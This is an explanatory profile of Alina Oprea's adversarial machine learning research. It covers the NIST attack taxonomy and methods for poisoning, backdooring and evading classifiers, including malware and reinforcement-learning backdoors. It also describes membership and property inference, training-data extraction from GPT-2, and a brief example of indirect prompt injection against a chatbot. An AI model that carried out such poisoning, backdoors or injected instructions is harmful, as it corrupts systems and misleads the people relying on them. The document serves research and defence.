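# Alina Oprea on attacks against machine learning and the poisoning of training data

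## Who is Alina Oprea, and how does the NIST taxonomy classify attacks?

Alina Oprea is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. She mainly studies adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. She also co-wrote NIST AI 100-2, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names and classifies those attacks. She does most of her research with others, often her doctoral students.

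Suppose a company wants a program that detects malicious files. Engineers collect many files, label each one "malicious" or "benign", and run an algorithm that adjusts a long list of numbers until the program's outputs mostly match the labels. This process is called training, and its result is a model. This model is a classifier because it sorts its inputs into fixed classes. In the next stage, deployment, the company installs the model on a mail server, where it classifies new, unlabeled files. An attacker can tamper with the files the engineers collect for training, or can wait until deployment and disguise a malicious file so that the model labels it benign.

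### From secure storage to detectors

Oprea studied mathematics and computer science in Bucharest and came to security in her last year there, through a cryptography class and a thesis on offline digital cash, according to Northeastern University's *New professor builds applications that combat cyberattacks* (2016). Her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, finished in 2007, was on cryptography for storage, including how someone who keeps files on another company's machines can quickly check that nobody has altered them. Her web page, *Alina Oprea*, lists nine years after that at RSA Laboratories, which belonged to the data-storage company EMC, followed by a move to Northeastern in autumn 2016 and a sabbatical at Google Research in 2022–2023.

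At RSA she kept working on storage for some years, but from 2013 many of her papers concern security logs. *Beehive*, by Yen, Oprea and colleagues, describes a system that read the logs of EMC's web proxies (the servers through which office machines reach the web), log-in and remote-access servers, and antivirus software. EMC produced about 1.4 billion log entries a day. Clocks were set to different time zones and network addresses passed from one machine to another, so much of the work was finding out which machine an entry belonged to.

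For each machine with one regular user, Beehive computed 15 numbers a day, such as how many websites the machine had contacted that nobody in the company had visited before, and how often the proxy had blocked it. Beehive had no labelled examples of infection to learn from, so it looked for machines unlike the rest. Its algorithm treated each machine as a point in space and started with all the points in one cluster. It then made the point farthest from its cluster's centre into a new centre, assigned every point to its nearest centre, and repeated these steps until no point lay farther from its centre than half the average distance between centres. Nearly all machines fell into one large cluster, and Beehive reported the others to the analysts as incidents.

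Over two weeks in spring 2013, Beehive raised 784 incidents, of which EMC's existing tools had caught eight. Yen and colleagues reviewed the incidents by hand and found that only about 25% were malware or looked suspicious enough for further study. Another 39% were breaches of company policy, such as video streaming, and 35% came from unrecognised software or browsing that may well have been harmless. Nobody knew how many infections EMC had, so the researchers could not measure how many Beehive missed.

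Five years later, in *MADE*, Oprea, Li and colleagues (2018) narrowed the search to web domains from which attackers send commands to machines they have already infected. They used a large enterprise's web proxy logs from 2015, about 300 million entries a day, and added outside data on when each domain had been registered and where its servers were. They first discarded domains that were popular, were long familiar to the company, or belonged to reputable advertising and content-delivery services. Antivirus engines had flagged about 0.25% of the remaining domains as malicious, and about 93% were unknown.

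Most earlier work had trained classifiers to tell malicious domains from benign ones. Oprea and colleagues thought such a model would be unreliable on unknown domains, which the analysts cared about most. They set aside the well-known benign sites and trained the model to separate malicious domains from unknown ones, so that it would estimate the probability that a new domain was malicious. The analysts could investigate about 50 alerts a week, starting with the domains most likely to be malicious. The final model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It had 500 trees and used 40 features. The most informative feature was the domain's age. Malicious domains had been registered for 191 days on average, compared with 2,404 for legitimate ones.

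In a month of test data, 97 of the 100 domains that MADE ranked highest were malicious. Outside threat services already knew 79 of them, and the team and the analysts confirmed the other 18 by hand. Precision fell to 76% over the top 200. The test was somewhat easier than real traffic because it kept every known malicious domain but only 50,000 of roughly 200,000 unknown ones. This made the known malicious domains about four times as common as they really were, so I expect precision in the top 100 would have been lower than 97% on the full month of data. Still, the enterprise ran MADE for more than a year, and the analysts found it useful.

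Attackers will adapt to a detector of this kind, and Oprea and colleagues considered how they might do so. An attacker could register a domain long before using it, change the volume of data sent, or stay below the five connections that MADE needed to score a domain. They left open the problem of how to find the best evasion strategy, especially without inside knowledge of the model. By then Oprea was already publishing research on attacks, and her first papers on corrupted training data date from 2017 and 2018.

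### Training automated defenders

She has also continued her defensive work. Two 2025 conference papers go beyond detection and train programs to choose the response. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and shifts towards those that score higher.

In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) trained five cooperating defenders in CAGE 4, a simulated company network. Each defender guards its own part of the network, sees only noisy alerts, and may have more than 200 possible actions. A master policy first decides whether to investigate or recover, and a sub-policy trained for that task then picks the machine and the action. In the version that did best, the master policy followed a rule from security practice, recovering if there were signs of compromise and investigating otherwise.

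This version had the best average score against all four simulated attackers. Scores are penalties, so nearer zero is better. Against the default attacker it averaged −130, compared with −180 for ordinary training of a single policy for each defender. Its recoveries were on infected machines 73% of the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary method. When a learned master policy replaced the rule, the score dropped back to −182, although 61% of recoveries were still on infected machines. So much of the gain in score came from human expertise. When the team added a third task, blocking traffic, for which they had no good rule, the expert version became unstable and the learned one did better. The attackers in all these tests followed fixed probabilities, and Singh and colleagues left opponents that adapt for later work.

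*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) builds on FlipIt, a game that Oprea published in 2013 with Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest. In FlipIt, two players compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Either can give up points to seize it at any time, and neither immediately learns of the other's move. PoolFlip also lets a player check who is in control, which takes fewer points than a seizure. In the experiments, a player gained one point for each of 100 time steps in control and lost one point for each check and two for each seizure. A defender who seized the server at every step would therefore lose points overall, even if nobody attacked.

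The team trained a defender against a pool of five scripted attackers, with the harder ones appearing more often. Its best version averaged 31 points, compared with 23 for a defender trained on the attackers one after another and 40 for specialists each trained against a single attacker. The gap was wider against attackers not used in training, 32 to 14. But those attackers were the same scripts with different timings, so the result is weak evidence of how the defender would do against a truly new opponent.

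### How NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks

Poisoning research began in security, with attacks on worm detection in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. As the field spread, different communities came to use different terms. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST AI 100-2. This voluntary guidance covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data, but not break-ins to the computers that run the models, which fall under ordinary cybersecurity.

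The first division is by type of system. Predictive AI outputs a label or a number, as the malware detector does; generative AI produces text, images or other content. Within each type, the taxonomy asks when the attack happens and what the attacker wants. For predictive systems there are three goals. An attack on availability makes the system useless to the people who rely on it, one on integrity makes it give the answers the attacker wants, and one on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. Here is how the main classes would look on the malware detector:

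| Class | Stage | Goal | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training | Availability | Slips in so many misleading files that the detector errs constantly and the company switches it off |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Integrity | Plants a few files so that one particular piece of malware gets through |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and deployment | Integrity | Plants benign-labelled files containing an odd string of bytes, then puts the same string into malware |
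| Model poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Supplies a ready-made detector after altering its internal numbers |
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Pads malware with harmless content until the detector calls it benign |
| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | Availability | Sends files designed to take a great deal of computing time |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Queries the detector to work out whether a certain confidential file was in the training data |
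| Property inference | Deployment | Privacy | Estimates what share of the training files came from one bank |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Uses the detector's answers to learn how it works or build a copy |

From here on, a poisoning attack means one that changes a model's behaviour by adding or altering some of its training data. An evasion attack alters an input without changing the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, here the string of bytes, so the attacker needs access to both the training data and the input.

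The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities. The attacker may control some training data, the model itself, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a "label limit", under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. Poisoning under this limit is called a clean-label attack. Anyone trying to poison a system like MADE would probably face this limit, because MADE took its malicious labels from antivirus engines.

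The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as any other user. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its internal numbers. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders can test against white-box attacks to learn how much damage is possible.

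For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round a developer's restrictions on a model. Suppose the company uses a chatbot alongside the detector. If a user persuades the chatbot to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware, that is misuse through direct prompting. An attacker could also hide a line in a suspicious file telling the chatbot to report that the file is safe. If the chatbot does so when the company's analysts ask it to summarise the file, the attacker has succeeded with an indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads.

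The classes overlap. The taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, and clean-label poisoning under two goals, so readers can often tell from an attack's name how it works but not what the attacker is trying to achieve.

### Three editions

In 2023 Oprea and Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, issued a draft of the taxonomy. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, then at the company Robust Intelligence, joined them as authors for the first final version in January 2024. The March 2025 revision added Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute. Its six authors state that they contributed equally, so no particular part can be attributed to Oprea.

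As NIST announced, the revision updated and reorganised the treatment of generative AI. It also added an index that gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Vassilev has said the index can help companies build compliance-checking products and universities design courses. NIST planned to update the document every year but appears to have missed that schedule. Its page for the 2025 edition mentions corrections from April and June of that year but no successor, and OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a catalogue entry updated in May 2026, still lists the March 2025 edition.

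### Students and collaborators

Many of Oprea's papers on attacks have a student as first author. Matthew Jagielski, whom she supervised with Cristina Nita-Rotaru, the co-director of her laboratory, led the 2018 paper on poisoning regression models. He finished his doctorate in 2021, went first to Google Research, and was still publishing with her in 2026. Giorgio Severi, first author of a 2021 paper on backdoors in malware classifiers, went to Microsoft in 2024. Talha Ongun, who worked on threat detection, went to the security company CrowdStrike in 2023. Harsh Chaudhari, whom Oprea lists as a current doctoral student, is first author of several of the later papers on privacy and on language models.

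Outside her own group, Oprea has written repeatedly with Jonathan Ullman on privacy, and with Battista Biggio on poisoning and on why attacks carry over from one model to another. One of her best-known papers, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), has twelve authors, including Nicholas Carlini as first author, Oprea, and Jagielski.

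## How can corrupted data or disguised inputs make a model fail?

Much of Oprea's early work on poisoning concerned linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. Training chooses the weights that give the smallest mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predictions and true values. Because the gaps are squared, points far from the predictions have a large effect on the weights, so a few well-placed false records can change the whole model.

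### Poisoning a regression

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, wrote the attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

*Choose P to maximise W(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).*

Here D is the clean training data, P the attacker's added points and θ the model's weights. L is the training error, sometimes plus a penalty on large weights, and W is the model's error on clean data. The engineers solve the inner problem when they train the model. The attacker solves the outer one, which requires working out what weights training would produce for each possible P.

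The attack starts from copies of real records with their labels flipped, then moves each copy in whatever direction raises the attacker's objective W. Finding that direction requires knowing how the fitted parameters θ\* shift when a poisoned point moves. Linear regression has an exact formula for this shift, because the derivative of the training loss L with respect to θ is zero at the best fit and must stay zero as the point moves. Earlier attacks on classifiers changed only each poisoned point's features and kept its label fixed. In regression the label is a number, so Jagielski and colleagues could adjust both.

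Oprea and her colleagues tested a poisoning attack on 1,400 records from each of three public data sets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on peer-to-peer loans, and house prices. The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 4% to 20%. In the worst case, the error rose to 155.7 times that of the clean model. With LASSO, a common form of regression, 20% poisoning changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients, and 8% poisoning changed it by at least 75% for half of them.

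A simpler attack needed only the mean and covariance of the data. It drew random points with those statistics and pushed their values to the extremes. It usually did somewhat less damage than the full optimisation, but on the house-price data it took about a tenth of a second instead of more than five minutes.

The same paper proposed a defence, TRIM. It fits a model to a subset of the data, measures how far each point lies from the model's prediction (its residual), keeps the points with the smallest residuals, and refits. It repeats this until the error stops changing.

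A training set might contain four clean points, (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and one poisoned point, (4,0). A least-squares line fitted to all five has a slope of about 0.29. It misses (4,0) by 2.35 and (4,4) by 1.65. Removing the point with the largest residual, (4,0), and refitting gives a line with slope 1 that passes through all four clean points.

The real algorithm starts from a random subset, here four of the five points. Four of the five possible starts lead to slope 1. But if the starting subset leaves out (4,4), the first line has slope −0.2 and (4,4) lies 2.8 away from it, farther than any other point. TRIM then leaves out (4,4) again and stops with the wrong line.

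Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on the error of plain regression models trained with TRIM. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. If TRIM finds the best possible subset, the model's error on at least a fraction 1 − α of the clean data is at most 1/(1 − α) times that of a model trained only on clean data. When α is 0.2, the limit is 1.25 times. TRIM may settle on a worse subset, which the proof does not cover.

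In the experiments it did much better than the bound, with errors no more than 1% above those of the unpoisoned models. Older methods for handling outliers sometimes did worse than no defense. On the house prices, Huber regression's error was more than three times that of an undefended model, because the poisoned points looked too much like ordinary data.

TRIM also requires the number of poisoned points as an input. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested what happens when that number is wrong. An estimate that is too low leaves some poisoned points in the training data, while one that is too high makes TRIM discard good data, which can raise the error. A defender would rarely know the right number, so I would treat the 1% result as close to a best case.

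### Damage confined to one group

An attack that multiplies a model's overall error is easy to notice. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020; conference version 2021), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues targeted a model's answers for one group of inputs and tried to leave its other answers unchanged.

The attacker needs a separate data set similar to the victim's. If its records carry annotations such as race or education, the attacker can pick everyone with a certain combination of them. Otherwise, the attacker trains a neural network on that data and uses the numbers in one of its last layers to sort the inputs into clusters, typically 100. Either way, the attacker adds members of the chosen group to the victim's training data with the wrong label. Unlike a backdoor attack, this attack needs no trigger in the input.

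Attacks usually worked better when they targeted clusters rather than annotated groups. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, adding 126 poisoned images to 25,000 real ones cut accuracy on one cluster by about 74 percentage points. In the attacks on the five worst-hit clusters, accuracy on images outside the targeted cluster fell by an average of 1.3 points. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a 74-point drop within it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.74 points, which an engineer could easily attribute to chance.

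The group can also be a demographic one. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and poisoning cut its accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. In a face data set, accuracy on the most vulnerable combination of race and age fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was exactly 40 points at all three poisoning levels, so the group probably had very few test images and I would not rely on the size of the effect. Still, this second model received only pixels, so it had learned differences between demographic groups without any labels for them. A company could miss such an attack if it checks only overall accuracy, or if it checks fairness by race and by sex but not by their combinations.

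Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning algorithms have no complete defence. Suppose n records fall into k separate groups, and the algorithm labels each group using only that group's records. The smallest group has at most n/k records. If an attacker adds an equal number of records with the opposite label to that group, the algorithm cannot distinguish the genuine half from the poisoned half. With 10,000 records in 100 groups, 100 poisoned records are enough.

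This applies to real systems to the extent that they learn group by group. Methods that label an input by its nearest neighbours do, and some evidence suggests that neural networks do too. But in the experiments, accuracy didn't fall to zero for any group, even with two poisoned points for every real one. The proof also leaves out human help, and people could discover the attack by carefully checking a varied set of examples, if they thought to include the right group.

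Existing defences had mixed results. The team gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and on the face data it cut the damage to one group from 48 points to zero, but the damage to another group rose from 24 points to 26. As the five-point example shows, this can happen when the poison pulls the model towards itself, because the clean points then have the largest residuals and TRIM discards them. A defence that looks for suspicious clusters found every poisoned face but discarded a quarter of the training data along with them, and the damage barely changed.

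Later papers, including *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) and *Fragile Giants* (2024), have studied why some groups and some models are easier to attack than others.

### Backdoors in security software

Flipping labels is hard in malware detection because antivirus engines usually supply the labels. But an attacker can still contribute files, since security companies collect many of theirs from services that accept submissions from anyone. Severi, Meyer and colleagues designed a clean-label attack for this situation in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020; conference version 2021). As in the earlier backdoor example, the attacker plants a trigger in harmless files and later adds it to malware.

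The team chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that works out how much each feature contributed to a model's decisions. One version of the attack picks the most influential features and gives them values that are rare or that point only weakly to either class, so the clean data does little to counter the poisoned examples. A stealthier version picks the feature and value most typical of benign files, keeps only the files that have that value, and repeats the search among them, so the resulting combination already occurs in real benign software.

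The main tests used EMBER, a public data set with 600,000 labelled Windows files for training and 2,351 features per file. With 1% of the files poisoned and a trigger of eight features, the model recognised fewer than 3% of the malicious files it had caught before. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 points on average.

That attacker could set any feature at will, but in a real program many features depend on one another, and careless edits can break the file. The team built a tool that could safely change 17 features. Limited to those features, and again with 1% poisoning, the strongest version of the attack still got about 44% of the backdoored malware past the model. Only 61% to 66% of the malicious files the tool successfully altered still behaved maliciously when run.

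One defence, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, removed all 6,000 poisoned files in the stronger attack and restored detection to about 99%. It found only 204 poisoned files when the attacker used a stealthier trigger. But the attacker had to give up some success for that concealment, and the model still caught 83% of the malware carrying the stealthier trigger.

Network traffic is harder to forge. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues attacked classifiers that used statistics computed over 30 seconds of connections, such as the number of connections and the total bytes sent, rather than data from single connections. An attacker can add connections but cannot remove other people's, and the added connections must follow network protocols. The team therefore chose the eight most informative statistics, set high target values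 for them, and searched real malicious traffic for the record closest to those values. They took a run of consecutive connections from that record as the trigger and inserted it into benign traffic.

On recordings of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), an attack that poisoned 0.1% of the training data succeeded up to 70% of the time against a model built from decision trees. With 1% poisoned, the success rate reached 95%. The attacker did not need to query the victim's model, because a decision tree trained on the attacker's own small data set identified the important statistics at least as well, on average, as querying did.

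Five of the same researchers, including Oprea, then worked with others on a defence, described in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). It relies on two limits on the attacker. Clean-label poison must be among the benign-labelled data, and a strong trigger must use important features. So the defender keeps only the most important features, 4 for traffic and 16 for files, and groups the benign-labelled points into clusters. Because poisoned points share a trigger, they tend to fall together in small clusters.

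The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it together with the malicious data. The defender then adds the clusters that this model predicts best, retrains, and repeats until the training set includes 80% of the clusters. The defender can discard the remaining clusters or "patch" them by replacing the values of their important features with values from the accepted data. The table shows the share of backdoored malicious test points that the model classified as benign.

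| Data | Training data poisoned | No defence | Discarding | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic | 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Botnet traffic | 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Windows files | 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| Windows files | 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |

Discarding clusters worked well on traffic and fairly well on files. But it also removed legitimate, unusual data, and about 2% of harmless Windows files set off false alarms, compared with about 1.6% after patching. Patching kept more of the data but failed on Windows files, where at 2% poisoning the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. A more selective choice of clusters to discard reduced the 21% to about 6%.

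Unlike many earlier defences, this one needs no trusted data, which is expensive in security because experts have to check it. But an attacker who knew about the defence could mix important and unimportant features so that the poisoned points no longer cluster. The team expected this to also weaken the attack, but did not test it.

### Poisoning without a fixed data set

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server without sharing their data. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022) that an attacker who blocks traffic from carefully chosen devices can sharply reduce the model's accuracy on a target group, even when the traffic is encrypted. Accuracy falls further if a few devices also send poisoned updates. To defend against this, they had the server call more often on devices likely to improve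 accuracy for that group.

Programs trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the automated defenders described earlier, can also pick up backdoors. Earlier attacks gave the program fixed false rewards when the trigger appeared. *SleeperNets* (2024) showed that fixed rewards often fail, and instead adjusted them to the situation during training. It also proved that, in the limit, this attack both succeeds and stays hidden. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, developed another class of backdoor attacks and advised engineers to isolate their training systems. Later defences include *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which works while the trained program is running.

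### Disguising the input

In the usual evasion attack, the attacker computes how each part of the input affects the model's output, then makes the small changes that best push the model toward an error. This works well on images because any pixel can change slightly without affecting the others, and the result is still an image.

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) applied the idea to neural networks that steer a car from camera images. In one example, an altered image changed the predicted steering angle from −4.25 to −2.25 and raised the squared error from 0.0016 to 0.05. The example shows an error in the model's output but does not show what a moving car would do. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) extended such attacks to physical vehicles and also covered attacks on their software and network connections.

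An attacker cannot change network data so freely. If the largest number of bytes in any one connection rises, the total must rise too, and packet counts must be whole numbers. An attack that ignores these rules may fool the model with numbers that no real traffic could produce. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019; journal version 2022) presents a general method for such settings, which improves the disguise step by step while keeping the values valid and the relations between features intact. The traffic backdoors of 2023 solved the same problem by replaying real connections.

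### Attacks that carry over

An attacker who does not know the target model can train a substitute, or surrogate, and hope that an attack that fools the surrogate will also fool the target. An attack that fools both is said to transfer. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied both evasion and poisoning, and found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target already is and how complex the surrogate is.

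Let g be the gradient of the target's error, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. The attacker cannot see g, so they follow the surrogate's gradient s instead. A small step of length ε then raises the target's error by about ε × |g| × cos(φ), where φ is the angle between g and s. A vulnerable target has a large |g|. A very complex surrogate's gradients may reflect quirks of its own training, so that s points away from g. The same reasoning applies to poisoning if the gradients describe the effect of moving a poisoned training point.

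In the experiments, poisoning attacks designed with one model sometimes worked well against another and sometimes lost much of their effect. In the malware work, a trigger designed with a neural network still reduced detection of backdoored files by about 82% when used against a model built from decision trees. In the subpopulation work, choosing the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network reduced the damage to around 16 points, from more than 60 for the worst-hit groups.

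An attacker who can pick a good surrogate in advance wastes fewer attempts. *Bad Citrus* (2022) proposes measuring the distance between models so that the attacker can start with the surrogate closest to the target. Among the image classifiers it compared, two versions of the VGG design were 1.9 apart, while one of them was 4.6 from a DenseNet model.

The question of which changes keep an input valid now also arises for language models. Some companies use them to check new code for security flaws before accepting it. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), the attacker may rename variables, insert comments or add branches that never run, but the altered program must still compile and contain the flaw.

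## How do models leak private data, and how does poisoning make it worse?

A model usually does better on its training data than on new records. Large neural networks can memorise individual records, even ones with random labels. Suppose a mental health clinic trains a model to predict how patients will respond to treatment. The model predicts one man's outcome with 99% confidence, but similar models trained without his record reach only 80%. His record was probably in the training data, so anyone who has his medical history can guess that he was a patient at the clinic.

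Membership inference relies on this difference in confidence. Attackers usually train stand-ins for the real model, called shadow models, on similar data, and include the record in the training data for only half of them. They then check which half's confidence is closer to the real model's.

Membership inference can also help an attacker recover training data. In the 2021 paper *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate text, then used membership inference to find passages copied from its training data. Oprea advised on the security goals and helped write the paper, while others wrote the attack code. The team verified about 600 memorised sequences. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported more than 30 million from GPT-Neo 6B, an openly available model.

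### Learning a group's share of the data

A company could use property inference to learn the demographics of a competitor's customers. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022), which Oprea co-authored, adapted the subpopulation poisoning described earlier to property inference. The paper appeared at a conference in 2023.

Say the attacker wants to know whether a group makes up 1% or 3.5% of the data. The attack has three steps:

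1. The attacker takes records from the group that have its most common label, changes the label, and adds these records to the training data.
2. The attacker builds practice data sets with each possible share, adds the same poison, and trains up to four shadow models per share. Their confidence on members of the group gives two bell curves, and the attacker sets a threshold between them.
3. Once the owner has trained the real model, the attacker queries it with about 1,000 members of the group and checks on which side of the threshold most answers fall.

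This works because a fixed amount of poison has more effect on a smaller group. Let *p* be the poisoned share of the data, *t* the group's share of the clean data, and *π* the fraction of the group with its most common label. If the model learns the true probabilities, the odds it gives to the wrong label become

*r + (1 + r) × the odds before poisoning, where r = p / (π(1 − p)t).*

Suppose *π* is 0.9 and a clean model gives the wrong label a 10% chance. With 0.4% poisoning, that chance rises to about 38% if the group makes up 1% of the data, but only to about 20% if the group makes up 3.5%.

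In an experiment on US census records, the attack could tell whether women in sales jobs made up 1% or 3.5% of the training data. It was right 96% of the time with 0.4% of the data poisoned, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight poisoned records were enough to tell, with at least 95% accuracy, whether a small group was present at all. An attacker without two candidate percentages in mind can still estimate a group's share by training shadow models on data with different shares and narrowing the range. For a data set in which 3.0% of the records were construction workers, the estimate was 32.6% without poisoning and 3.1% with 1% poisoning.

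The closest earlier attack, by Mahloujifar and colleagues, trained 500 shadow models for each candidate share. In a test of whether women made up 30% or 50% of the records, SNAP was right 91% of the time with 3% poisoning, compared with 57% for the earlier attack. SNAP also ran 56.5 times faster. However, SNAP used the model's confidence scores, while the earlier attack used only the model's labels. When both used only labels, at a poisoning rate chosen to suit SNAP, the gap was smaller, with SNAP right 98% of the time and the earlier attack 70%.

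SNAP still requires an attacker who can add training records and who knows the model's design, the training method and the size of the data set. The attacker also needs similar data to train the shadow models.

### When the model gives only a label

A bank may tell loan applicants only whether they were approved, without a confidence score. Earlier membership attacks for such cases measured how far an input had to change before the model's label changed, which took about 2,500 queries per record. On CIFAR-10 images, one such attack found 1.3% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records, compared with the 1% that random guessing would find.

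Poisoning had already helped attackers who could see confidence scores. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each target raised the share of members found on CIFAR-10 from 16.2% to 91.4%, again with 1% false alarms. But when *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) combined this kind of poisoning with a label-only attack, the share fell to zero. With too many copies, the model mislabels the target whether or not the real record is in the training data, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell the difference.

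Chameleon, which Oprea co-wrote, chooses the number of mislabelled copies separately for each target record. The attacker trains eight shadow models without the target record and checks their average confidence in its correct label. If this is above 15%, the attacker adds a mislabelled copy and trains again, until confidence falls to 15% or a set number of rounds is reached. A model that has also trained on the real record loses confidence more slowly, so at this point it will often still give the correct label.

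Next, the attacker makes 64 altered versions of the image, for example by flipping or cropping it, and uses only versions on which the shadow models behave much as they do on the original. The attacker submits these to the real model. If the real model labels most of them correctly, the original was probably in the training data.

| Data | Poisoned copies per target | Members found, earlier attack | Members found, Chameleon |
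|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 3.5 | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 3.6% | 52.5% |

*Both attacks wrongly flagged 1% of non-members.*

The poisoning lowered the models' ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. But the number of copies grows with the number of targets. For 500 CIFAR-10 targets, the attacker added about 700 images to a training set of 25,000.

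The share of accusations that are correct also depends on how many candidates are members. On CIFAR-10, about 96% of Chameleon's accusations would be correct if half the candidates were members, but only about 19% would be if one in a hundred were. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect someone therefore gains much more than one who tests names at random.

### Differential privacy and how to audit it

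Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. Let *A* be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *O* of possible models,

*Pr[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in O] + δ.*

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance. If δ is zero and the record is equally likely to be in the training data or not, no membership test can be right more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4.

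The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on small batches of records. DP-SGD limits the size of each record's contribution to an adjustment (clipping) and adds random noise.

Differential privacy protected against Chameleon but made the model less accurate. Chaudhari and colleagues found that ε = 100 cut the share of members found on CIFAR-10 from 22.6% to 6.1%, and ε = 4 cut it to zero. But at ε = 4, the model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 49.4%.

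Differential privacy did little against SNAP, because it hides individuals but not group statistics. The attack identified the share of Black people in census data at least 98% of the time for every ε from 1 to 8. For white men, its success rate fell to 75% at ε = 1, but at that setting the model was almost useless on that group. Chaudhari and colleagues suggested limiting each user's queries and filtering out poisoned data, but left evaluating these defences to later work.

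The ε that engineers quote comes from a mathematical proof and is an upper bound, so the true privacy loss could be much smaller. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning to find a lower bound. They trained many models on clean data and many on data with *k* poisoned records, then applied a test for signs of the poison to each model. If the test fires with probability *p₀* on one set of models and a smaller probability *p₁* on the other, then

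*ε ≥ ln(p₀/p₁)/k.*

Suppose the test gives a positive result with probability 0.30 on poisoned data and 0.05 on clean data. If one record changed, ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.79. If four records changed, the bound is about 0.45 per record. These bounds ignore δ and sampling error. With 500 training runs on each data set, requiring 99% confidence would lower the one-record bound to about 1.12.

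Standard backdoors were poor tools for this audit, since they rely on a few records causing large nudges, which DP-SGD clips. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea instead found the direction in which the clean data varied least and put their poisoned records there. Even a small nudge in that direction stood out. Here are their best results for a small neural network that told T-shirts from trousers:

| Proved upper bound on ε | Measured lower bound, fixed starting weights | Measured lower bound, standard random starting weights |
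|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| None (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.79 |

With 500 runs, even a perfect test could not have produced a measured bound above 4.54. With fixed starting weights, the measured bounds were roughly four to seven times below the proved ones. Either the training was more private than the proofs could show, or a better attack would close the gap.

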